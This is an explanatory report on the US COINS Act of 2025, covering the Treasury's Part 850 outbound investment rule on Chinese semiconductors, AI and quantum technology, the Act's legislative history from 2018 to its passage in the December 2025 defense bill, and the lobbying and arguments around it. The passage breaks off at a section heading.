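# The COINS Act: how the United States put limits on outbound investment into law

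## What limits on American investment in Chinese technology existed before the Act?

Before the COINS Act, the Treasury had been running a program since January 2025, under an executive order, that restricted American investment in certain Chinese technologies. The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act of 2025, or COINS Act, mostly builds on that program and limits investment in certain technologies in China and five other countries. It became law on December 18, 2025 as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), a yearly defense bill to which Congress often attaches other measures. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026), it is the first US statute to set up a specific program restricting outbound investment (investment by Americans in companies, projects or funds abroad).

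### Why money going out became a security question

American policy has generally favored open investment in both directions, so restrictions on outbound investment need justification. The official argument rests more on the "intangible benefits" that often accompany American money than on the money itself. The preamble to the U.S. Treasury's regulations, *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024), lists these benefits: standing and prominence, help with management, access to networks of investors and talent, access to markets, and an easier time raising more money. If a well-known California venture fund buys a tenth of a Chinese chip start-up, for example, the start-up gains an experienced adviser and new contacts as well as cash, and other investors are more likely to consider it. The security worry is that the Chinese government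 can then compel the company to share what it develops with the military or the intelligence services. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Wiseman and Tang (2026), in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*, that capital can speed up military capabilities "just as surely as technology transfer can."

This argument explains why the rules restrict private stakes most and mostly exempt publicly traded shares, because someone who buys a few hundred listed shares does not advise the company's managers. One objection is that money is useful by itself. The Congressional Research Service notes that some members of Congress think passive portfolio investment also supports Chinese firms in strategic sectors and want the rules to cover it.

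The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews individual foreign investments coming into the country, mostly mergers and acquisitions. Export controls govern goods, software and technical know-how going out. Neither of these older tools is designed to stop an American fund from investing in an AI company in Beijing and helping it hire, as long as no controlled technology is transferred. A separate set of sanctions bars Americans from buying the publicly traded securities of companies on the Treasury's list of Chinese military-industrial companies.

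That securities ban is an entity-based control, in which the government names companies and investors avoid them. The outbound program is mainly sector-based. It covers every Chinese company working in a given field of technology, whether or not US officials have heard of it. A list is much easier to obey because an investor can look a name up, but it reaches only the companies that officials have already found, which is a serious weakness when the targets are young start-ups. A sector rule covers those start-ups too, but it requires each investor to find out what the company it plans to invest in does.

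### The 2018 attempt

Congress came close to regulating some outbound deals in 2018, when it rewrote the CFIUS statute in the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA). An early version of the bill, sponsored by Senator John Cornyn and Representative Robert Pittenger, would have let CFIUS review deals in which an American "critical technology company" supplied a foreign partner with both its intellectual property and the help needed to use it, through a joint venture or "any type of arrangement," as quoted on JD Supra.

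Large technology companies fought this provision. In *Statement of Christopher Padilla* (2018), IBM's vice president for government affairs told the Senate Banking Committee that the caseload would jump from about 250 a year to many thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, and that even selling a server with technical support to a bank in Singapore could need review. Padilla argued that foreign competitors would take the business, and that Congress should instead use export controls, agreed with allies where possible. General Electric also objected, and *US tech companies win changes in bill to limit China access*, a Reuters report in the Deccan Chronicle, named Alphabet, Facebook, Intel and Qualcomm among the companies lobbying for changes. Cornyn answered on the Senate floor that joint ventures were "essentially acquisitions by another name" and that export controls had "inherent limitations,"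 as quoted in Bloomberg's *Top Senate Republican Cornyn Slams Tech Lobby's CFIUS Bill Push*.

The Senate committee removed the provision, as the companies wanted, and the law that President Trump signed on August 13, 2018 relied on export controls instead (Shearman & Sterling, 2018). Padilla's objection to the text had some merit. The provision applied to friendly countries as much as to China, and it left regulators to define the "ordinary customer relationships" it excluded. The objection is much weaker against the kind of rule the Treasury eventually wrote, which covers a few technologies in one country.

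### The 2023 executive order

After further bills on outbound investment failed to pass, President Biden acted without Congress, issuing Executive Order 14105 on August 9, 2023. The order relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets a president restrict transactions after declaring a national emergency. Biden declared one over the efforts of "countries of concern" to develop technologies critical for military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities. An annex listed only China, along with Hong Kong and Macau. The order covered three sectors (semiconductors and microelectronics, quantum information technologies, and artificial intelligence) and set up a ban on the most dangerous investments and a duty to report a wider group.

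The executive order left nearly all the details to the Treasury, which took more than a year to work them out. The Treasury received 60 comment letters on a first outline, published a full draft in June 2024, and issued the final regulations on October 28, 2024. They took effect on January 2, 2025 as Part 850 of Title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which is why they are called "the Part 850 rule." The COINS Act did not immediately change them, as the law firm HSF Kramer points out, and they stay in force until the Treasury finishes new ones.

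### How the Part 850 rule works

Under this rule, "there will not be a case-by-case review of transactions," according to the U.S. Treasury's *Additional Information on Final Regulations Implementing Outbound Investment Executive Order (E.O. 14105)* (2024). The Treasury also does not publish a list of the companies covered. The investor has to work out whether a deal is banned, reportable or outside the rule, and is liable for getting it wrong. In practice, the investor's lawyers apply the tests in the U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Rule* (2024).

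The rule binds any "U.S. person," which means a citizen or permanent resident wherever they live, an entity organized under US law (including its foreign branches), or anyone who is in the United States. An American company must also take "all reasonable steps" to stop a foreign entity it controls, such as a subsidiary, from making a banned investment, and must itself report any reportable investment the entity makes. Control means holding more than half of the entity's votes or board power, or being a fund's general partner or investment adviser. An American executive at a foreign fund may not direct a banned deal, but can comply by recusing themselves from the negotiation, the paperwork and the decision.

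The target of the investment must also be a "covered foreign person." This is usually a company that has its headquarters, main place of business or legal registration in China and works in one of the listed technologies. A company elsewhere also qualifies if it does such work and Chinese persons own at least half of it. So does a parent company that has a stake, a board seat or contractual control in covered Chinese firms, if those firms account for more than half of its revenue, profit, capital spending or operating costs. Without that test, American investors could put money into such firms through a holding company in a third country.

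What the target does then decides the tier:

| Sector | Banned | Reportable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Semiconductors | Chip-design software; chipmaking equipment; design of the most powerful chips; fabrication of advanced chips (for logic, 16/14 nanometers or below); advanced packaging; supercomputers | Design, fabrication or packaging of any other integrated circuit |
| Quantum | Quantum computers and their critical components; certain sensors, networks and communication systems | Nothing |
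| AI, by use | Systems designed exclusively or intended for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use | Systems designed for those uses but outside the ban; systems intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or the control of robots |
| AI, by training compute | More than 10^25 operations, or more than 10^24 if the training data are mainly biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations |

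An AI system can fall under the ban because of either its purpose or the computing power used to train it. A small model for picking out weapons targets is covered however little computing power went into it, and a general chatbot is covered if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The reporting threshold is 10^23 operations. The ban's threshold is lower for biological models, presumably because they can be dangerous at a smaller size. A company that only fine-tunes someone else's model for its own internal, non-commercial use generally does not count as developing an AI system, unless the use is sensitive, such as surveillance.

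One part of the rules depends on who the target is. If the target is on certain government lists, including the Commerce Department's Entity List (companies that need a license to receive American exports) and the Treasury's list of Chinese military-industrial companies, the ban applies to any activity the rules cover, even one that would otherwise only have to be reported.

The rule also applies only to certain kinds of deal. It covers buying equity or a right to future equity, converting such a right into shares, and lending on terms that resemble ownership, such as a share of profits or a board seat. It also covers building a new facility or business in China, forming a joint venture, and investing as a limited partner (one who puts money into a fund without managing it) in a foreign fund that is likely to invest in the three sectors. Licensing, consulting and procurement contracts are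 outside the rule unless someone uses them to evade it, so much of what worried IBM in 2018 was never covered.

The biggest exception to the rule is for publicly traded securities, on any exchange in any country, along with index funds, mutual funds and exchange-traded funds. A limited partner's stake in a fund is exempt if the committed capital is $2 million or less, or if the fund promises by contract not to use that money for covered deals. These exceptions don't apply if the investor gets rights beyond the standard protections of a minority shareholder. This fits the theory about intangible benefits, because an investor needs influence to help a company in ways other than funding it. The rule also exempts, among other things, employees' stock options, commitments that were binding before January 2, 2025, and buyouts that remove all Chinese ownership and leave the company outside the rule.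 The Treasury can exempt a particular deal in the national interest if the investor applies, which is the closest the program comes to deciding case by case.

These rules depend on what the investor knew. "Knowledge" includes actual knowledge, awareness of a high probability, and reason to know. The Treasury judges it by what a "reasonable and diligent inquiry" would have found, and considers whether the investor questioned the target, sought assurances in the contract, checked public and commercial databases, and followed up on evasive answers. An investor who learns only after a deal that it was covered has 30 days to report it, even if the deal was of a kind the rules prohibit.

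An investor must report an ordinary reportable deal within 30 days after completion. The investor may go ahead without waiting for an answer, and may receive only an acknowledgment. When the Treasury issued the rule, the maximum civil penalty was $368,136 or twice the value of the deal, whichever was greater. Willful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison, and the Treasury can force an investor to sell a banned stake.

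### What the program has produced

The first penalty shows that the rule covers even small direct investments. In April 2025, a Chinese fund controlled by the American company Amidi, LLC invested about $92,478 in Noematrix, a private Shanghai company that develops AI and robotics. Amidi, the parent of the start-up investor Plug and Play Tech Center, did not report the investment, and the Treasury fined it $200,000, more than twice the amount invested, as described in *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026). The department imposed the fine in July 2026 and announced it on October 7, according to Simpson Thacher's *Treasury Announces First Enforcement Penalty* (2026). The investment was legal, but Amidi had to report it. The $2 million exception did not apply because it covers limited partners' stakes in funds, and the rule sets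 no minimum size for direct investments.

The Treasury received only about 100 such notifications in the program's first 21 months or so, from venture capital firms, asset managers, investment banks, and individual investors and entrepreneurs, according to its *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). In 2024 it had based its paperwork estimates on 318 notifications a year from 180 filers. That rate would have produced more than 550 over the same period, over five times the actual number. Investors may have stopped investing in Chinese chips and AI altogether, restructured their deals to fit an exception, or failed to file. The forecast may also have been too high. The count doesn't show which explanation is right, and it leaves out the deals that the ban stopped, which matter most for judging the program. The Treasury says it has been watching for investments that may have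 been banned or that nobody reported.

### Why an executive order was not enough

The limits all depended on one emergency declaration. Such an emergency lapses unless the president renews it every year, and the U.S. Treasury lists a renewal notice dated August 6, 2025. A president could let the emergency lapse, revoke the order or rewrite the annex that names China without a vote in Congress.

On January 20, 2025, the day Trump returned to office, the administration ordered a review of whether the program included "sufficient controls." According to the law firm McDermott, a later memorandum raised the possibility of extending restrictions to publicly traded securities and to money from pension funds and university endowments. These steps pointed toward a tougher program, and Trump kept the emergency in effect. But a president could also narrow the rules without Congress, perhaps as part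 of a trade deal with Beijing. This gave supporters of the restrictions a practical reason to want a statute, which only Congress could repeal.

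## How did the proposal change between 2021 and 2025, and how did it become law?

In 2021, well before Biden's order, Senators Cornyn and Bob Casey, a Pennsylvania Democrat, proposed a law creating a government committee to review individual investments. By 2023 they had reduced the proposal to a requirement to report such investments. The version that became law in 2025 has no review committee, but it lets the Treasury ban some investments and require reports of others. Before it passed, Congress had dropped the idea twice from the annual defense bill and once from a continuing resolution, a stopgap that keeps the government funded when regular spending bills are late.

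The proposal went through several bills with different contents, though a common account has Cornyn and Casey reintroducing the same "COINS Act" until it passed. The 2023 measure was the Outbound Investment Transparency Act. Casey lost his seat in the 2024 election, so Cornyn's lead Democratic partner in 2025 was Catherine Cortez Masto of Nevada.

| Bill | Countries | Technologies | Tool | Fate |
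| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National Critical Capabilities Defense Act (2021) | "Countries of concern," such as foreign adversaries | Very broad | Case-by-case review | Never became law |
| Outbound Investment Transparency Act (2023) | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea | Six sectors | Reports only | Senate adopted it 91–6; negotiators left it out of the fiscal 2024 NDAA |
| H.R. 760 (2023) | China | Military and surveillance companies | Sanctions on named companies | Passed a House committee; never became law |
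| H.R. 6349 (2023) | Mainly China | Listed sectors | Bans and reports | Never became law |
| COINS Act of 2024 | China | Chips, AI, quantum and others | Bans, reports and optional sanctions | Fell with the continuing resolution |
| FIGHT China Act (2025) | China | Chips, AI, quantum, hypersonics, supercomputers | Bans, reports and optional sanctions | Senate attached it to its fiscal 2026 NDAA |
| COINS Act of 2025 | China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Venezuela under Maduro | The same five fields | Bans, reports and optional sanctions | Law since December 18, 2025 |

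### From reviewing deals to reporting them

The National Critical Capabilities Defense Act would have set up an interagency committee with very broad authority over American investment in countries of concern, according to the American Action Forum's *Senate Defense Bill Amendments Would Increase Scrutiny of Capital Flows*. Cornyn and Casey tried to attach it to the NDAA for fiscal year 2024. Some senators objected to its scope, so the sponsors offered several narrower versions. The Biden administration, which was preparing its own order, also encouraged them to scale the bill back, according to *Insight into the Senate's Outbound Investment Mechanism* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

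The Senate adopted the Outbound Investment Transparency Act as an amendment on July 25, 2023, by 91 votes to 6. It covered advanced semiconductors, AI, quantum technology, hypersonics, satellite-based communications, and networked laser scanning systems with both civilian and military uses. Investors would have had to notify the Treasury 14 days before making a deal, according to *Cornyn, Casey Outbound Investment Amendment Passes Senate* (2023), from Senator John Cornyn's office. The Treasury could not have blocked the deal. Supporters of later bills kept citing the 91–6 vote, but the amendment only required disclosure, so a senator who opposed any ban on investment could have voted for it.

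In some ways this mild bill went further than the measures that followed. It covered passive investments, as CSIS points out, while the Part 850 rule and the 2025 bill exempt publicly traded securities. It also required notice before a deal, which would have given officials time to contact the investor, whereas under Part 850 the report arrives 30 days after the deal is completed.

The House defense bill had no matching provision, and House members disagreed about the approach. H.R. 760, the Chinese Military and Surveillance Company Sanctions Act, was entity-based and would have imposed sanctions on particular Chinese companies. H.R. 6349, from Michael McCaul, the Republican chair of the Foreign Affairs Committee, was sector-based, like the Senate amendment. Patrick McHenry, the Republican chair of the Financial Services Committee, preferred sanctions and opposed the Senate's text.

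McHenry prevailed, and on December 7, 2023, Senator Dan Sullivan, an Alaska Republican and a cosponsor of the amendment, complained on the Senate floor that one retiring congressman had overruled 91 senators. In the speech, published in the Congressional Record as *China* (2023), Sullivan described a lunch two weeks earlier at which he and Cornyn pressed the new House speaker, Mike Johnson, to keep the provision. Sullivan recalled that Johnson said the provision might not make it into the NDAA but promised a House vote on McCaul's bill, which Sullivan considered "a little bit tougher." By the time of the speech, the press was reporting that Johnson might set up a commission to study the issue instead.

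### Two failures in December 2024

A year later the measure had much stronger backing from congressional leaders. Johnson and the Democratic Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, both wanted it in the NDAA for fiscal year 2025. This time the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, kept it out, according to Semafor's *US Congress drops China investment curbs from defense bill* (2024). Three people familiar with the negotiations confirmed to Fox News that Jeffries had demanded this.

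Semafor's *Restrictions on US investment in China may find spot in upcoming funding* (2024) reported that Jeffries objected to adding the investment limits because he opposed an unrelated provision that Republicans had insisted on. That provision stopped the military's health program from paying for gender-transition treatment for service members' children if the treatment could leave them sterile. His objection baffled supporters of the investment limits. Jeffries's office did not confirm the explanation, telling Semafor only that "everyone remains at the table" and that nothing was agreed until everything was. Fox News gave the same explanation as speculation, so it is plausible but not established.

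*What to expect in Washington (December 18)* (2024), from the consulting firm EY, instead blames McHenry for blocking the language from the defense bill and other must-pass bills that year. McHenry was still opposed, and Johnson had spent months trying to settle the dispute among Republicans. But for the final decision in December, the evidence against Jeffries is stronger. It includes Cornyn's speech of December 10, in the Congressional Record's *China* (2024), in which Cornyn accused Jeffries of blocking the provisions but added that Jeffries had returned to the negotiations over the previous day.

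The continuing resolution was the last chance to pass the measure that year. Cornyn told the Senate on December 16 that Johnson and Schumer had both promised to include it, and added, "I know they will keep their word" (Congressional Record, 2024). The funding bill that negotiators released the next evening contained the measure, whose full name was the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act of 2024. FDD Action (2024), an advocacy group, urged Congress to keep it in the bill.

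Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican on the House Financial Services Committee, and Senator Tim Scott, the top Republican on the Senate Banking Committee, had reportedly negotiated the text. It combined the rival House approaches of sanctioning particular companies and regulating whole sectors. EY lists three changes from earlier drafts, each of which softened the proposal. The new text let the president choose whether to impose the sanctions, gave agencies more time to write the rules, and dropped a new power for the Securities and Exchange Commission.

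The agreement lasted about a day. Elon Musk, then a close ally of President-elect Trump, attacked the whole funding bill in a series of posts on X, Trump also opposed it, and House Republican leaders dropped it. They replaced it with a shorter bill that left out the investment limits. That bill failed on December 19, when 38 Republicans and nearly all Democrats voted against it, as Axios' *Hakeem Jeffries pulls off a pre-Trump power play* (2024) describes. Congress then kept the government open with another narrow bill that also left out the limits.

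### Did Musk sink the bill to protect Tesla?

Rosa DeLauro, the top Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, had pressed Jeffries's office to put the investment limits in the funding bill. On December 20, she wrote to congressional leaders that Musk "may have sought" to upend the agreement in order to remove the limits. Her letter, published by her office as *DeLauro in Letter to Congressional Leadership* (2024), describes Musk's interests in China. Tesla's Shanghai plant made about half of the company's cars, and sales of those cars brought in nearly a quarter of its 2023 revenue. Tesla had also begun building a $200 million battery factory nearby and was waiting for China to approve its self-driving software.

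There is little evidence that these interests explain what Musk did. His public complaints were mainly about the bill's cost, its length and a pay raise for members of Congress, and he did not appear to mention the China restrictions, according to The Hill's *Democrat accuses Musk of tanking spending bill over China restrictions*. The bill ran to about 1,500 pages, so he could have objected to many other provisions.

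It is also unclear how much the measure would have cost Tesla. DeLauro notes in her letter that supporters of investment limits had wanted them to cover large batteries, which suggests that the bill did not cover them. The closely related 2025 bill did not list cars or batteries either, and it exempted transfers of money from an American parent company to its subsidiary in China. Self-driving software is a more plausible worry, since the 2025 bill did cover some AI. NOTUS's *Republican China Hawks Say the Next Government Funding Bill Won’t Have China* adds that many of the China provisions that failed with the bill, not only the investment limits, would have hurt Musk's businesses. DeLauro showed that Musk had a possible motive, but not that he acted on it.

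### The FIGHT China Act

Supporters did not try again when government funding next ran out, in March 2025. Johnson's majority was tiny, and John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House select committee on China, told NOTUS that a "cleaner" funding bill was more likely to pass. Supporters instead introduced a separate bill, the Foreign Investment Guardrails to Help Thwart (FIGHT) China Act.

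Cornyn introduced the Senate version, the *Foreign Investment Guardrails to Help Thwart China Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), on March 13 with 13 cosponsors. They included Cortez Masto, Schumer, both leaders of the Banking Committee (Scott and Elizabeth Warren), and David McCormick, the Republican who had defeated Casey. Barr introduced the House version, H.R. 2246, on March 21. Much of the bill probably came from the 2024 agreement. A draft dated the day before negotiators released the funding bill (U.S. Congress, 2024) contains the same clause as the 2025 bill, authorizing $150 million for the Treasury in each of the first two years.

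The bill covered only China, including Hong Kong and Macau. Its main provisions let the Treasury ban investments in "prohibited technology" and obliged it to require reports on other covered investments within 30 days after a deal. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Foreign Investment Guardrails to Help Thwart (FIGHT) China Act* (2025) set detailed technical limits. A supercomputer, for example, counted if it could reach 100 petaflops (100 million billion calculations a second) at double precision within 41,600 cubic feet.

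Many of these limits matched the Part 850 rule, but some were stricter. For AI, the bill kept roughly the rule's limit of 10^25 training operations but also covered any company whose models relied on chips powerful enough to fall under certain American export controls. A Chinese start-up training a small model on such chips could therefore have been off limits. The Treasury could have updated the technical limits but not added a new category to the banned list by itself.

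The House bill also covered existing investments. It would have required the president to bar Americans from holding securities of companies on the Treasury's list of Chinese military-industrial companies, starting a year after enactment, unless the president waived the ban for a particular company. The whole law would have lapsed if the Commerce Secretary took China off a list of foreign adversaries, so an administration could have ended it without a vote in Congress.

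On October 7, Cornyn, Cortez Masto and Sullivan filed the bill as an amendment to the Senate's NDAA. The Senate agreed by voice vote to attach it (LaRoss, *Senate passes investment, export control measures in defense bill*, 2025), so there is no count of supporters to compare with the 91–6 vote in 2023. The Senate then passed the defense bill 77–20 on October 9 (LegiScan, *US SB2296*, 2025).

The Senate amendment as filed two days before the vote, printed in the Congressional Record (2025), set the reporting deadline at 30 days after completion, as the House bill does. *Cornyn, Cortez Masto, Colleagues’ Outbound Investment Legislation to Counter China Passes Senate* (2025), from Senator John Cornyn's office, gives the deadline as 14 days, which would make the final Act's 30 days look like a concession to investors. Unless senators changed the text before the vote, the 14 days is probably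 a mistake, perhaps left over from the 2023 bill.

### The compromise of December 2025

The measure again ran into difficulty in the House, where some Republicans on the Financial Services Committee had reservations. Barr said the committee had hoped to hold a hearing on outbound investment, but the government shutdown that autumn prevented it. As a result, members never got to offer amendments in committee, according to the Washington Examiner's *IVF, China, and housing*. Microsoft and other technology companies had also raised technical concerns. In early December, disagreements over the measure helped delay the release of the whole defense bill.

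House and Senate negotiators released their compromise on December 7. It revived the COINS name, though the Senate Banking Committee (2025) still called it the FIGHT China Act that day. The Act kept the bill's combination of bans, reports and optional sanctions but differed in two main ways.

The compromise also changed the list of countries, adding Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro. Simpson Thacher & Bartlett's *Report from Washington* (2025) explains that American sanctions already largely prohibited new investment in companies there, so the expansion is smaller in practice than it looks. The additions would matter much more if a president lifted those sanctions, because the limits on sensitive technologies would remain.

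The change in who sets the technical limits matters more for China. The FIGHT China Act had put them in the statute, but the compromise left them to the Treasury. Limits based on computing power or chip size go out of date quickly, which is a good argument for letting an agency revise them. But the Treasury can also loosen them, and Congress gave up some of the control that supporters had wanted from a statute. Removing the numbers may also have helped the negotiators finish, since they no longer had to agree on each threshold, though none is on record giving that reason.

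The House passed the $900 billion defense bill on December 10 by 312 to 112, and the Senate passed it a week later by 77 to 20, according to Chief Investment Officer's *Senate Passes $900B Defense Bill That Restricts Investment in China*. Trump signed it on December 18. Because members voted on the whole bill, the totals are weak evidence of how many would have supported the investment limits alone.

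### What changed between 2024 and 2025

Support for the limits probably grew less than their eventual passage suggests. Johnson, Schumer, Cornyn, Barr and Scott all backed them in December 2024, and the limits might well have become law then without the fight over the funding bill.

Several obstacles had gone away. McHenry had retired. Some doubts remained on the Financial Services Committee, but Barr, one of its senior members, was now the bill's House sponsor. Jeffries does not appear to have blocked the measure again. The NDAA was also a safer vehicle than a funding bill that Republicans were already inclined to attack. Bloomberg Government's *Military Policy Bill Moves Closer to Passage* (2025) described the compromise as designed to reach Trump's desk with as few problems as possible.

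In 2024 Trump had helped bring down the bill that carried the limits, but in 2025 his administration was working on tougher limits of its own, which it had floated in its America First Investment Policy memorandum. Congress "struck first," in the words of Dechert's *U.S. Outbound Investment Goes Hypersonic* (2025), while that work was still under way. Senator John Cornyn could now present the measure as working in conjunction with the president's own policy, as his office did in *Cornyn, Cortez Masto, Colleagues’ Outbound Investment Measures Signed into Law* (2025) the day after Trump signed it. The link to Trump's policy probably made the measure easier for hesitant Republicans to accept, especially since the compromise left most of the detail to his Treasury.

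## Who lobbied for and against it, and how strong were their arguments?

By 2025, few organized groups openly opposed limits on investment in Chinese technology. Business groups had fought the 2021 bill and its review committee, but after Biden's 2023 order they mostly asked for clearer definitions and more exceptions. Among opponents, Patrick McHenry did the most to delay the limits. As a House committee chairman, he kept them out of the 2023 defense bill. Supporters had good evidence that American investors had backed Chinese companies whose technology had military or surveillance uses, but the figure they quoted most overstated how much American money was involved.

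### The supporters

The House select committee on China supplied much of the evidence. In 2024 it reported that five American venture capital firms had invested more than $1.9 billion in Chinese AI companies that it linked to the military or to human rights abuses, and at least $1.2 billion in Chinese semiconductors, according to Fox Business' *US VC firms investing billions in Chinese AI, military and tech firms*. Mike Gallagher, who chaired the committee in 2023, wanted a law broader than the Treasury's planned rules and told Semafor that Wall Street could accept tougher limits "as long as there is certainty."

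Several conservative policy groups agreed. In *Outbound Investment Conservative Coalition Letter*, Griswold, Coates, Duesterberg and colleagues (2023) asked congressional leaders to keep the Senate's reporting rule as a starting point and preferably add restrictions. The signers included officials of American Compass, the Heritage Foundation and the Coalition for a Prosperous America, which represents domestic producers.

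On November 26, 2025, FDD Action (2025) organized a letter with 22 signers. They included Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the defense software company Palantir, Oren Cass of American Compass, and researchers at the Hudson Institute and Heritage. They signed as individuals, so the letter doesn't show that Palantir or Heritage took a position on the Act. The signers said American capital had also helped China in biotechnology and critical minerals processing, neither of which is among the Act's five fields.

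Manufacturing groups had a different reason for joining. The Alliance for American Manufacturing's *Cosponsor the National Critical Capabilities Defense Act* (2022) backed the original bill as a way to stop companies from moving critical production to rival countries. The Coalition for a Prosperous America wrote a similar letter with a textile makers' council and the Main Street Alliance, *CPA, Main Street Alliance, NCTO Letter to Congressional Leadership*. The later bills covered only a few advanced technologies and did much less about offshoring, but the Alliance for American Manufacturing still called the 2023 Senate measure "a good first step."

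Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy advocacy group, pushed for the limits in the December 2024 funding bill, according to Axios' *Tech measures in limbo after CR collapse* (2024). Even a financial industry group, the American Securities Association, wanted Congress to ban Americans from buying shares on mainland China's stock market, as the Coalition for a Prosperous America reported from a House hearing.

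### Open opposition and requests for exceptions

The clearest business opposition came in 2022, when House members tried to put the review committee into a larger bill on competition with China. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2022) listed the committee among the bill's "harmful provisions" and called it an "ill-defined new bureaucracy." In a June letter to Congress, the Chamber, the National Foreign Trade Council (2022), the American Chemistry Council, the technology lobby TechNet and other associations said they "firmly oppose" the latest draft, which they considered extremely broad and impossible for businesses to comply with. The US-China Business Council (USCBC) was also "strongly opposed."

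The business groups' tone changed once the Treasury began writing narrower rules. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported "a balanced regime" and asked the Treasury to define terms such as "joint venture" and to give advisory opinions on doubtful deals (*US Chamber Comments Outbound Investment NPRM Treasury*, 2024). USCBC (2024) asked Congress and the administration to agree on one set of rules.

By September 2025, the Chamber's long list of requests to Congress for the defense bill ranged from firefighting foam to housing but didn't mention outbound investment (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2025). *Key Vote Letter on the NDAA* (2025), by Neil Bradley, the Chamber's chief policy officer, later supported the final compromise, also without mentioning the investment limits. The Chamber may have lobbied on them privately, but it didn't treat them as a reason to oppose the bill.

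Investment groups mostly wanted to protect particular kinds of investment. The Investment Company Institute (ICI, 2025), which represents mutual funds and other asset managers, urged the Treasury to keep the exceptions for publicly traded securities and registered funds. ICI argued that without the fund exception, tens of millions of households would have to check whether a mutual fund held a covered Chinese company. It also asked the Treasury to ignore a shareholder's right to propose board candidates unless the shareholder used it. Shareholders with as little as 1% of a listed Chinese company often have this right, and under the Part 850 rule, having it could disqualify an ordinary investor from the exception for public securities.

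Semafor reported that Wall Street lobbyists had feared since 2023 that Congress would go further than the Treasury, and hoped Democrats would write a bill close to the Treasury's plan. What some of the largest financial lobbies wanted in 2025 is less clear. No public letter on the Act is easy to find from SIFMA, which represents securities firms and banks, or from the Managed Funds Association, which represents hedge funds. Federal lobbying disclosures list the issues a client lobbied on and its total spending, but they need not give its position or the amount spent on each bill.

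### Does American investment speed up Chinese military technology?

McHenry asked supporters the hardest questions in a letter to Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen (House Financial Services Committee, 2023). He requested up to ten Chinese technologies that came from investments the planned order would ban, up to ten examples of know-how that American investors had passed on, and an estimate of how long a ban would delay China.

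Supporters mostly answered with examples of companies. Peter Harrell of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told a House committee that early American venture capital was "absolutely essential" to the growth of ByteDance, which created TikTok, and SenseTime, which makes facial recognition software, according to the Coalition for Prosperous America's *House Foreign Affairs Committee Considers More China Restrictions*. SenseTime is the better example because its technology has obvious uses in surveillance. Both cases suggest that American investors can help a Chinese company grow, but they don't show how much longer China would have taken to gain a particular military capability without that help. The 2025 letter called the pattern "documented, recurring, and continuing today" but did not estimate the delay either.

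The best-known figure on the size of the investment is misleading. According to the Congressional Record, Cornyn told the Senate on December 16, 2024, that American investors accounted for 37% of the $110 billion that Chinese AI companies raised from 2015 to 2021. He credited a US-China Economic and Security Review Commission report that had cited another analysis. The numbers match those in a study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which used the investment database Crunchbase.

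CSET found that at least one American investor took part in 401 deals, or 17% of those it recorded. These deals raised $40.2 billion, or 37% of the money raised in all the recorded deals, but that sum includes money from Chinese and other foreign investors. If an American fund put $5 million into a $100 million round, for example, the whole $100 million counted. CSET warned that it did not know how much of the $40.2 billion was American. Americans therefore supplied at most 37% of the total, and possibly far less.

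Cornyn's speech also used figures that can't be measuring the same thing. He valued American investments in Chinese AI at $221 billion and in semiconductors at $21 billion, then said that more than 90% of American investment in "these sectors" was in semiconductors. The AI figure is also twice what all Chinese AI companies raised in CSET's data. Cornyn described it as a market value at the end of 2020, so it probably includes listed shares in large technology companies, and the limits mostly exempt listed shares. The select committee's $1.9 billion is more useful because it counts what five known firms invested.

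McHenry's main figure also had a weakness. He wrote in May 2023 that American venture deals in China had fallen 87% since 2018, but he cited a report from May 2021, which could not have covered the last two years of that period. He was right that investment had declined. *Statement for the Record* (Bauerle Danzman, 2024) uses data from the research company PitchBook to show that American investment in Chinese companies peaked in 2018 and that the 2023 total was 30% of the 2021 total. This measure covers acquisitions and private equity as well as venture capital.

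Most of that fall came before the Treasury's rules took effect in January 2025, so the rules can't have caused it directly, though investors may have expected them. The PitchBook data end too early to show how much further investment fell in 2025 and 2026. The earlier decline weakens the case that new limits were urgent, but it also means the limits would cost American investors less than in 2018.

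### Would other investors replace the Americans?

China has plenty of its own money. In his letter, McHenry cited its $3 trillion in reserves and its 2022 current account surplus of $417.5 billion. CSET's data support him, since Chinese investors alone made 92% of the AI deals that had no American participant.

Sarah Bauerle Danzman, a professor at Indiana University who once worked on CFIUS reviews, accepted much of this at a July 2025 hearing, published as the House Financial Services Committee's *U.S. Policy on Investment Security* (2025). China can "throw a lot of capital at a problem," she said, but it wants the know-how and technology that come with American investors' money. This is a good answer for venture deals and joint ventures, but it gives little support to those who wanted to ban purchases of listed shares.

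Investors from other countries have expertise too. *National Venture Capital Association Comments on Advance Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2023) warned that much of the same money would still reach Chinese start-ups through foreign funds, while American funds would lose business and insight into the Chinese market. The Coalition for a Prosperous America reported that Emily Kilcrease of the Center for a New American Security, who thought limits were needed, also told Congress that money blocked on one route "will go somewhere else." The usual reply is that allies should adopt similar limits. The signers of the 2025 letter hoped a US law would encourage them to, but until enough allies do, the prospect of foreign investors replacing American ones is probably the strongest objection to the program.

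McHenry also argued that Americans should stay invested so they could steer Chinese technology companies and spread Western standards. Griswold and colleagues replied that Chinese businesses succeed only as long as the Communist Party allows it, and that Beijing had changed the behavior of American companies more often than the reverse. McHenry himself wrote in his letter that American venture firms typically get control, board seats or private technical information when they invest. This weakens his case, because investors with that much influence can also give a company a lot of help and would be harder to replace than he suggested.

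### Named companies or whole sectors?

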